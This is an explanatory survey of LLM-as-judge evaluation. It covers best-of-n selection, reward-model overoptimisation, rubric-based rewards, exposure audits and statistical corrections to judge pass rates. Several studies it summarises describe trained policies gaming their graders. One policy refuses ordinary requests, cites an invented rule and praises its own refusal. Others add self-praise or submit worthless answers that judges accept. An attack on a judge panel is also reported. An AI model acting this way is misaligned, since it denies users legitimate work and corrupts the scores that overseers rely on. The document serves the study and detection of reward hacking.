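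The defence first collected every judge's view of the image independently, then discarded any quoted statement that contradicted the majority of the other judges. This blocked 85% of the forgeries and wrongly discarded 5% of genuine, correct statements. It reduced the accuracy lost to forgeries from 20 points to half a point. Even without an attacker, Shu found no clear gain in accuracy from showing judges another judge's real opinion, so there seems little reason to let them confer before they vote.

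None of these studies tried an attack tuned against a whole panel at once. Maloyan and Namiot leave open how well their defences would hold up against attackers who adapt to them, and they used old models as judges. None of the studies compared voting rules under attack either. Requiring a unanimous vote should make it hardest for an attacker to get a bad output accepted, but it also lets anyone block a good output by fooling a single judge. Until someone runs those tests, the 19% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know which models are on the panel or can't query all of them. A policy being trained against the panel has an advantage over that attacker, because the panel scores every output it produces.

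## What happens when a model is trained or selected against its grader?

Developers optimize against a grader when they train a policy on its scores or when they just generate many answers and keep one that passes. In the second case, most of the answers that pass can be wrong even if the grader is right 95% of the time.

### Selection

Suppose a model solves 2% of a set of hard problems, and a grader passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right, and the grader passes 19 of them. The other 980 are wrong, and it passes 49. So 49 of the 68 answers it passes, or 72%, are wrong.

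A developer who keeps trying until an answer passes will need about 15 attempts on average, and the accepted answer will be wrong 72% of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't lower that error rate, because every accepted answer is equally likely to be wrong. A better model would lower it. If the model solved half the problems, only 5% of the answers accepted by the same grader would be wrong.

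False acceptances matter far more here than false rejections. If the grader accepted every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall only from 72% to 71%. The false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% to bring that share down to 10%. Grading each accepted answer a second time would cut the share to 12% if the errors in the two grades were independent, but would change nothing if the grader repeated its mistakes.

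*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports success rates this low, with a model answering some problems correctly in 1% of attempts or fewer. At a 1% success rate, 84% of the answers that the grader in the example accepted would be wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* measured the effect on small programming tasks. The researchers accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger hidden set of tests to find which of those were wrong. Weaker models had more wrong programs among their accepted ones. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The researchers then gave each correct program one point and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When the penalty was larger than one point, the best number for some weak models was zero.

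The same thing happens when a grader gives scores and the developer keeps the highest. Suppose each score *S* is the output's true quality *X* plus an unrelated error *Z*, both normally distributed. Then the expected quality of an output with score *s* is

E[*X* | *S* = *s*] = E[*X*] + (*s* − E[*X*] − E[*Z*]) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the grader's errors average zero but vary as much as quality does, an output that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. So the score of the output the developer keeps tends to be too high, even though the errors cancel out over all outputs. Quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. For quality to fall, the errors would have to be worse than this, for instance by growing as the outputs become stranger.

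### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed in 2022 that quality does fall in practice. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large "gold" reward model replaced human labellers. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the answer with the highest score out of *n*. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

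Two formulas fit the gold score *R*. In both, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model:

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the grader's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

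Selection moves the outputs only a little. The distance *d* it moves them grows slowly with the number of attempts *n*, since *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Going from 1,000 attempts to 60,000 raises *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2. Training isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

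### Judges that reason

Reasoning before scoring makes many LLM judges more accurate on fixed test sets. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning also makes judges safer to train against.

Liu and colleagues followed the 2022 design with newer models. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others were first trained to copy the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training small chat models for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the trained chat models on 1,000 new requests.

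The policies hacked the judges that didn't reason. Most of these policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and gave a higher peak before it, but no judge size prevented it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores also kept rising, slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the best-studied policy refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge still gave high scores after they rewrote its prompt several times, even when they added rules against this trick.

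The trick also worked on a public benchmark. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The policy, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, also produced deceptive outputs. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

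The usual test of a judge revealed none of this. The table shows how closely the small judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and how the gold judge eventually rated the policies trained using the small judges.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
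| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The judges that the policies hacked included the one with the highest agreement, and two judges with almost identical agreement led to opposite results. The small judge may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by copying its reasoning, so whatever fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. This can't fully explain the results, since the same trick also fooled GPT-4.1.

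Policies trained with the reasoning judges got far higher scores from the gold judge, but a refusal doesn't help a user who asked for an essay. The benchmark result is also less general than it sounds, because policies that started from two Qwen models didn't reach the same level. A judge newer than GPT-4.1 might catch this trick, but the policy fooled judges far more capable than itself.

### Which flaw does a policy find first?

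Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether a developer can predict a judge's failure before training starts. They took 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, including the near-empty replies that many judges accept and bare claims that the answer is correct. For each kind they calculated its exposure:

exposure = share of the policy's responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

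The expected number of undeserved rewards from a pattern in a training step is the number of responses multiplied by the rate at which the policy produces the pattern and the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses, a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time receives about six rewards a step. One that the policy produces only 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time receives fewer than one, but it would look more dangerous if only the judge were tested.

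The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained it to produce them, by briefly fine-tuning it on its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of those answers with the patterns, each at one of three rates. They then ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of those runs.

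The table shows how well each measure predicted the outcome. The last column gives the chance that the measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It covers the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Measure, taken before training | First exploited pattern named | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
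| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

Judge accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing did. It is a single number per judge, so it can't be used to identify which pattern is dangerous, and it is measured on ordinary test sets, which contain few worthless answers. It also ranked two closely related judges in the wrong order. The judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted a lone punctuation mark on 63% of problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one.

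All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting model solved in one or two of eight attempts. There was none on easy problems, which it solved in five to seven. The explanation lies in GRPO, the training method that most of these studies use. GRPO has the policy attempt each problem several times and compares the rewards within that group. If there are eight attempts and the judge passes a share *q* of them, each passing attempt gets the weight

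√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

Early in training, the exploitable judges passed about 20% of attempts on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, which gives weights of about 1.9 and 0.7. A worthless answer that fooled the judge therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. Honest answers to easy problems usually passed anyway, so the policy had little to gain there by switching to worthless ones. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the pattern fits the selection example, where the grader's mistakes also did the most damage when right answers were rare.

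Lyu and colleagues tested the idea again with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs of patterns that exposure ranked differently from one of its two factors. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. It doesn't predict what happens afterwards, and in several runs a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later took over.

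These experiments cover only one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, 300 training steps and patterns the researchers already knew. Without planting, the policy exploited nothing in those steps. A larger policy trained for longer may invent patterns that nobody has listed, as the Llama policy did.

### Rubrics as rewards

Many tasks have no single correct answer to grade against. For these, developers often reward a policy based on how many rubric criteria a cheap LLM judge marks as met. The judge can misapply the rubric, and the rubric can omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

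In one study, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and a verdict counted as wrong if all three rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

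The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds and in similar proportions. For example, both judges accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, and both gave credit for claims an answer only implied.

Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for a poor rubric. The three panel models preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they scored 2.9 points lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale.

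About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% depended on whether the answer was correct or left something out. The easiest way to satisfy such a rubric is to keep adding material. The judges that worked without a rubric were also LLMs, so their verdicts aren't ground truth. But LLM judges are better known for favouring long answers than short ones, so their preference for the shorter, original answers is more convincing.

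Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases to see when a policy would discover them. The judge added a bonus whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

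The policy learned to exploit a feature sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers early on, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on each of two datasets. This fits the exposure account, because training that rewards good answers also makes their incidental features more common. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

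One remedy is to keep changing the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on other benchmarks as training went on. With the full rubric, the policy's score from Claude on science questions peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. With about half the criteria missing at each step, it fell 16.4 points. The method helped less on medical questions. Removing criteria costs nothing extra, but it only slowed the decline. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

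### Comparing the remedies

#### Stopping early

If quality peaks and then falls, a developer can keep the policy from around the peak. The training judge's score can't show where the peak is, because it usually keeps rising. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model affected the gold score much as stopping early did, but someone still had to choose its size.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require an outside grader. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. However, the panel scored answers with the same rubric, so the signal probably can't reveal that the rubric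 is bad.

An LLM agent can also search training records for the point where hacking began. The best version Wang and colleagues tested found all six cases, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six. But the agent could compare early outputs with late ones, which a developer watching a live run can't do until the hacking has begun.

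Stopping training early doesn't raise the peak score. Mahmoud's medical policy peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but with the stronger judge it reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

#### A held-out grader

A grader that plays no part in training can show the peak directly. An expensive grader is practical here because it only needs to grade a sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues 20 times as much per token as the training judge. In the earlier example of a run with 512,000 grades, checking 300 outputs every 25 updates would take 6,000 grades. At 20 times the price, that would add about a quarter to the grading bill.

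Liu's experiment shows how a separate judge can fail. The gold judge took no part in rewarding the policy, yet its score jumped just as the policy mastered the deception. A developer who relied on that score would have continued training and kept the worst version. The gold judge had also taught the training judge how to score, so a grader that does neither is a better choice. GPT-4.1 did neither and still failed, though it comes from the same company as the gold judge. Reading the outputs revealed the problem at once. People are a weaker safeguard when a policy learns to argue convincingly for wrong answers, as happened with Wen's readers, so a scripted check is worth adding wherever part of the task allows one.

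The held-out score also becomes less trustworthy each time a developer uses it to choose between versions, because this selection favours versions that the held-out grader overrates.

#### Retraining the judge

Fixing a judge's flaws one at a time, after a policy has exploited them, may achieve little. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. In both, the policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

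Broader training works better when there is a reference answer. xVerify, a small model built to compare answers with references, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Zhao's retrained judge also rejected nearly all near-empty replies. There is no comparable success for open-ended tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest repeatedly training the judge on a policy's newest tricks, or using several judges and prompts, but they didn't test either.

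#### Auditing exposure first

An exposure audit needs few samples and can prevent a wasted training run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy, about 5% of the number one training run produces, and tested every pattern on each judge. A developer could use the results to reject a judge or to fix the flaw a policy is most likely to find first.

The audit can detect only patterns that are on its list and that the policy already produces. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, a sample of 4,000 would probably contain none. An audit of the Llama policy before training would almost certainly have missed its invented rules, since the strategy took hundreds of steps to emerge. It makes sense to repeat the audit during training and to add to the list any patterns found by reading the outputs that the judge scores highest.

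## When is a cheap automated grader good enough for measurement?

When nobody gains by fooling the grader and a developer only wants to know how well a system works, a flawed grader may be good enough, depending on the purpose. To estimate a pass rate, the developer has to know how often the grader passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones. A ranking is reliable only if these error rates are about the same for every system, and tracking one system over time works only if they stay steady as the system changes.

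### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from its verdicts. Let *q* be the share of outputs that the judge passes, *s* the share of good outputs that it passes, and *t* the share of bad outputs that it fails. The true share of good outputs is then

*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a judge passes 62% of outputs, with *s* = 0.90 and *t* = 0.80, the true rate is 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%.

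The judge's two kinds of error almost cancel in this example. But with the same error rates, a system with a true rate of 20% would score 34%, and one with a true rate of 95% would score 86.5%. The judge overrates systems whose true rate is below 67% and underrates those above it.

The developer has to estimate *s* and *t* from outputs that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues simulated evaluations with 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels. Their corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

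Correcting the rate widens the interval. In the example above, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 8 points. Averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the judge would give a margin of 6.8 points. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of the pass rate.

A more accurate judge would reverse that result. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judging is easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. If error rates differ between kinds of output, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes estimating them separately for each kind.

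### How a ranking reverses

Suppose the same judge grades a second system, B, whose bad outputs are more convincing. The judge fails only 60% of B's bad outputs, compared with 80% of system A's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 55% |
| Good outputs passed (*s*) | 90% | 90% |
| Bad outputs failed (*t*) | 80% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 67.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 67.9% |
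| Corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 55% |

The judge scores the worse system 5.5 points higher than the better one. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A's outputs saves the cost of labelling B's outputs, but it widens the false lead to 7.9 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case from MMLU-Pro, a hard set of questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions, but two LLM judges scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the judges' results with the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the true difference was well outside the confidence intervals.

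The correction made things worse because it divides by *s* + *t* − 1, known as Youden's *J*. A judge with a *J* of 1 is perfect, and one with a *J* of 0 passes good and bad outputs equally often. The smaller *J* is, the more the division magnifies any mismatch in error rates. The two judges had *J* values of only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's biology answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

So it makes sense to calculate *J* for each system before comparing them, and to distrust the comparison if the values are low or far apart. Similar values don't guarantee a correct result. In mathematics, the differences in *J* were small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. The judges' scores still showed gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

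High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader with 90% agreement can overrate one system by ten points and underrate another by ten. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order.

They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses. Suppose a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and every system it grades is right whenever the judge is right. The systems then differ in accuracy only on questions the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer there contradicts the judge's and can only lower the score, so the best system comes last. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but grading ten leading models against answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate,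 still put them badly out of order.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels more efficiently than the error-rate correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for any science where predictions cost much less than measurements. To estimate a pass rate, a developer has the judge grade a large set of outputs, and has both the judge and people grade a small random sample. The developer then takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge's pass rate on the sample exceeds the human one.

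Suppose an automated grader passes 62% of 1,000 outputs. On another 200, it passes 63.5% and people pass 61%. The grader's pass rate on those 200 is 2.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 62 − 2.5 = 59.5%. This estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is, provided the 200 outputs are a random sample and the human labels are right.

A bad judge can still add noise, so a later version called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

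estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's verdicts. In the example, the best λ is about 0.59, which gives 61 + 0.59 × (62 − 63.5) = 60.1%. The judge's verdicts suggest the sample was slightly easier than the large set, so the formula lowers the human figure of 61%.

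Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the error-rate correction, and that no method beats PPI++ on pass-or-fail verdicts without further assumptions. Their formulas give these 95% margins of error for a judge with *s* = 0.90 and *t* = 0.80 and a true rate of 60%:

| Method, with 200 human labels | 1,000 judge verdicts | Unlimited judge verdicts |
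|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.0 | ±6.8 |
| PPI | ±6.0 | ±5.2 |
| PPI++ | ±5.2 | ±4.8 |

Matching the last figure with people alone would take about 400 labels, so this judge saves half of them.

PPI also works for comparing two systems. People and the judge score both systems on the same inputs, and the method corrects the difference between the scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when judge scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's score differences and people's. A correlation of 0.63 therefore saves about 40%. A negative correlation also saves labels, because λ then becomes negative too.

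In the biology case, PPI++ with separate labels for each model did put Gemma ahead. But it estimated a lead of 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8, so even the best method was inaccurate with judges this poor. Ordinary PPI is also unsuited to leaderboards that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next, because it assumes that the choice doesn't depend on the votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to that case.

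### Why the saving is at most half for frontier models

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated system is at its task, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of the answers, wrongly rejecting 5% of all answers and wrongly accepting another 5%. Only 10% of the answers are wrong, so the judge misses half the failures, and half of the answers it rejects are good. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is about 0.20, which means it saves 20% of the labels. If all its mistakes were wrong rejections, it would save 44%. The proof shows that no other split saves more than 50%.

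In the paper's experiments on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the saving was often well below half. It exceeded half only when one of the best models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those models are all obsolete, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge with a reference answer or a precise rubric may have a much easier job than the system it grades. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, it could in theory make each label worth up to eight times as much, rather than twice. Current judges fall far short of that on general chat preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters 68% of the time. If each vote is treated as a choice between two sides that each win half the time, that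 level of agreement would save only about 13% of the labels.

An LLM judge is a poor substitute for human labels when someone needs a precise, unbiased score for a new leading model. It is more useful for rough comparisons during development, where mistakes do little harm and developers can check surprising results by hand.

### Tracking one system over time

If the judge's error rates stay constant, its scores understate the size of a change but still show its direction. Old human labels may no longer be valid for correcting the size.

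Suppose a developer labelled a sample when the system's true rate was 60% and the judge's pass rate was 62%, and has subtracted two points ever since. The system then improves to 80%. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, it now passes 76%, and subtracting two points gives 74%, so a gain of 20 points looks like 14. The error-rate formula gives the true rate, (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 80%. Lee and colleagues claim this as the formula's main advantage over PPI. The labels used in the formula stay valid when the pass rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same.

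That condition becomes less likely to hold as the system changes. A better model's remaining mistakes may be subtler, which lowers *t* and exaggerates the improvement. Labelling a small new sample after each major change would reveal this. A new version of the judge is easier to check, because the developer can run it on outputs people have already labelled.

Repeated checking also produces false alarms. A team that runs 20 independent weekly tests at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing changes. According to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A team that keeps adding labels until a difference looks significant will too often find differences that aren't real.

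### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Researchers often justify a judge by reporting its agreement with people, but there is no accepted level at which agreement becomes good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people and the judge grade the same random sample of 50 to 100 outputs.
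2. The researcher sets one person aside and measures, for each output, how well that person and the judge each match the remaining people.
3. The researcher counts the share of outputs on which the judge matches them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
4. A paired *t*-test checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
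5. The researcher repeats this for every person and adjusts for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose that, on 100 outputs, the judge matches the others better than the first person does on 10, worse on 16 and equally well on 74. The judge does at least as well as the person on 84% of outputs, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The judge wins clearly with an allowance of 0.2 (*p* ≈ 0.004) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (*p* ≈ 0.22). The result can therefore depend on the allowance, and a researcher could easily choose one that gives the result they want after seeing the data.

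Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. Examples in the prompt generally helped, while step-by-step reasoning and ensembles didn't bring similar benefits. With so many combinations, some may have passed by chance, so a developer should test the chosen judge again on new outputs.

A judge that passes can reasonably stand in for one of those particular people, which is a low standard if they were careless crowd workers. The test also doesn't measure whether the judge errs at the same rates on different systems, so a judge that passes could still produce the reversed ranking above. Replacing a whole team with one judge is riskier than replacing one member, because different people's mistakes partly cancel, while the judge repeats its own.

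### Choosing which outputs to label

So far the human labels have come from a simple random sample, but a developer can do better by using the judge's scores to choose which outputs to label. In the simplest version, the developer groups outputs with similar scores, labels the same proportion of each group, and averages the human labels, weighting each group by its size. For a judge that only passes or fails outputs, this is as precise as PPI++ when there are many verdicts.

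Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the benefit of more elaborate methods on three sets of human preferences and a fourth set in which people checked whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 systems. With ten score groups, adding a PPI-style correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because using the judge's scores in the sampling had already provided most of their benefit.

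Some methods instead concentrate labels where the judge seems unsure. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) reports that this can save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need. Liu and colleagues adapted a later version of the idea. Their version beat random labelling for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple groups for only four. These methods also assign fewer labels to outputs that the judge grades wrongly with high confidence, which are the outputs that need labels most.

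Using a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest gave mixed results. One such method lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems but helped in only one of eight tests on preferences. Its 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. More accurate individual scores didn't always lead to picking the best system more often, so a developer who mainly wants a ranking should test the method on rankings.

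Metric Match, the method from Unell and colleagues that cut the number of labels by about a third, instead estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. It draws 20 random candidate samples and picks the one that best reproduces the judge's overall agreement with other models. People then label that sample. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random sampling.

This sample isn't random, so the estimate can be biased. Unell and colleagues accept this bias because an unbiased estimate from 25 labels may be too noisy to use. The method works only if samples that are representative of agreement between models are also representative of agreement between the judge and people. Models share many of their errors, so this assumption could fail where all of them are wrong.

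### Escalating uncertain cases

The methods above improve an average. If each verdict matters, a developer can use a cascade, which sends a cheap judge's uncertain cases to a stronger grader. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade that guarantees a level of agreement with people, which the user chooses. It accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence is high enough to meet that level. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, a chain of judges that began with cheap models reached it while deciding almost 80% of the cases.

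The other 20% got no verdict. Dorner and colleagues point out that leaving such cases out of a score can bias it, because a system may do better or worse than usual on the cases that judges find hard. A developer measuring a pass rate should have people grade the cases without a verdict.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested escalation from Jev, the very cheap decision model described earlier, to GPT-6 Astra. They had Jev judge each pair in both orders to settle its verdict, and escalated the pair if Jev's confidence fell below a threshold. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, they escalated 31%, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone.

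Grading 1,000 pairs costs about 4 cents with Jev and $12.18 with GPT-6. Running Jev on each pair in both orders and sending the 310 uncertain pairs to GPT-6 should cost $0.09 + $3.78 = $3.87, or about 32% of the cost of using GPT-6 for every pair. The measured cost was 41%, probably because uncertain pairs are longer or take more reasoning.

| Grading 1,000 items | Items sent to GPT-6 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
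| Jev alone | 0 | $0.04 |
| Jev, then GPT-6, original benchmarks | 310 | about $5.00 |
| Jev, then GPT-6, two harder new tasks | 740 | about $9.10 |
| GPT-6 alone | 1,000 | $12.18 |

On the two new tasks, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. Jev and GPT-6 together matched GPT-6 exactly but saved only a quarter of the cost. The savings in dollars are small unless the stronger grader is a person. At $5 per grade, having people grade 310 items costs $1,550, compared with $5,000 for all 1,000.

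Setting the threshold requires labels from the task at hand. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li and colleagues cut that risk to about 5% by requiring a safety margin. Confidence also predicted accuracy less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On long prose with no reference, every LLM judge they tested had high confidence but accuracy close to chance. Escalation never catches these confident mistakes, so people should also grade a random sample of the accepted verdicts.

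### When attacks change the outputs

All these methods assume that the human-labelled outputs resemble the ones the judge will grade. Safety testing often breaks that assumption. Researchers attack a model with altered requests, and a judge decides whether each reply is harmful. The attack's success rate is the share of requests that get at least one reply judged harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined four specialised safety judges that had agreed well with people in earlier tests. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and five kinds of attack on four open models, and people labelled 6,642 of the replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

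The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. When the researchers repeated the harmful requests unaltered, one judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model, so no single pair of error rates could correct its scores for both. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help, and on some kinds of request almost all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

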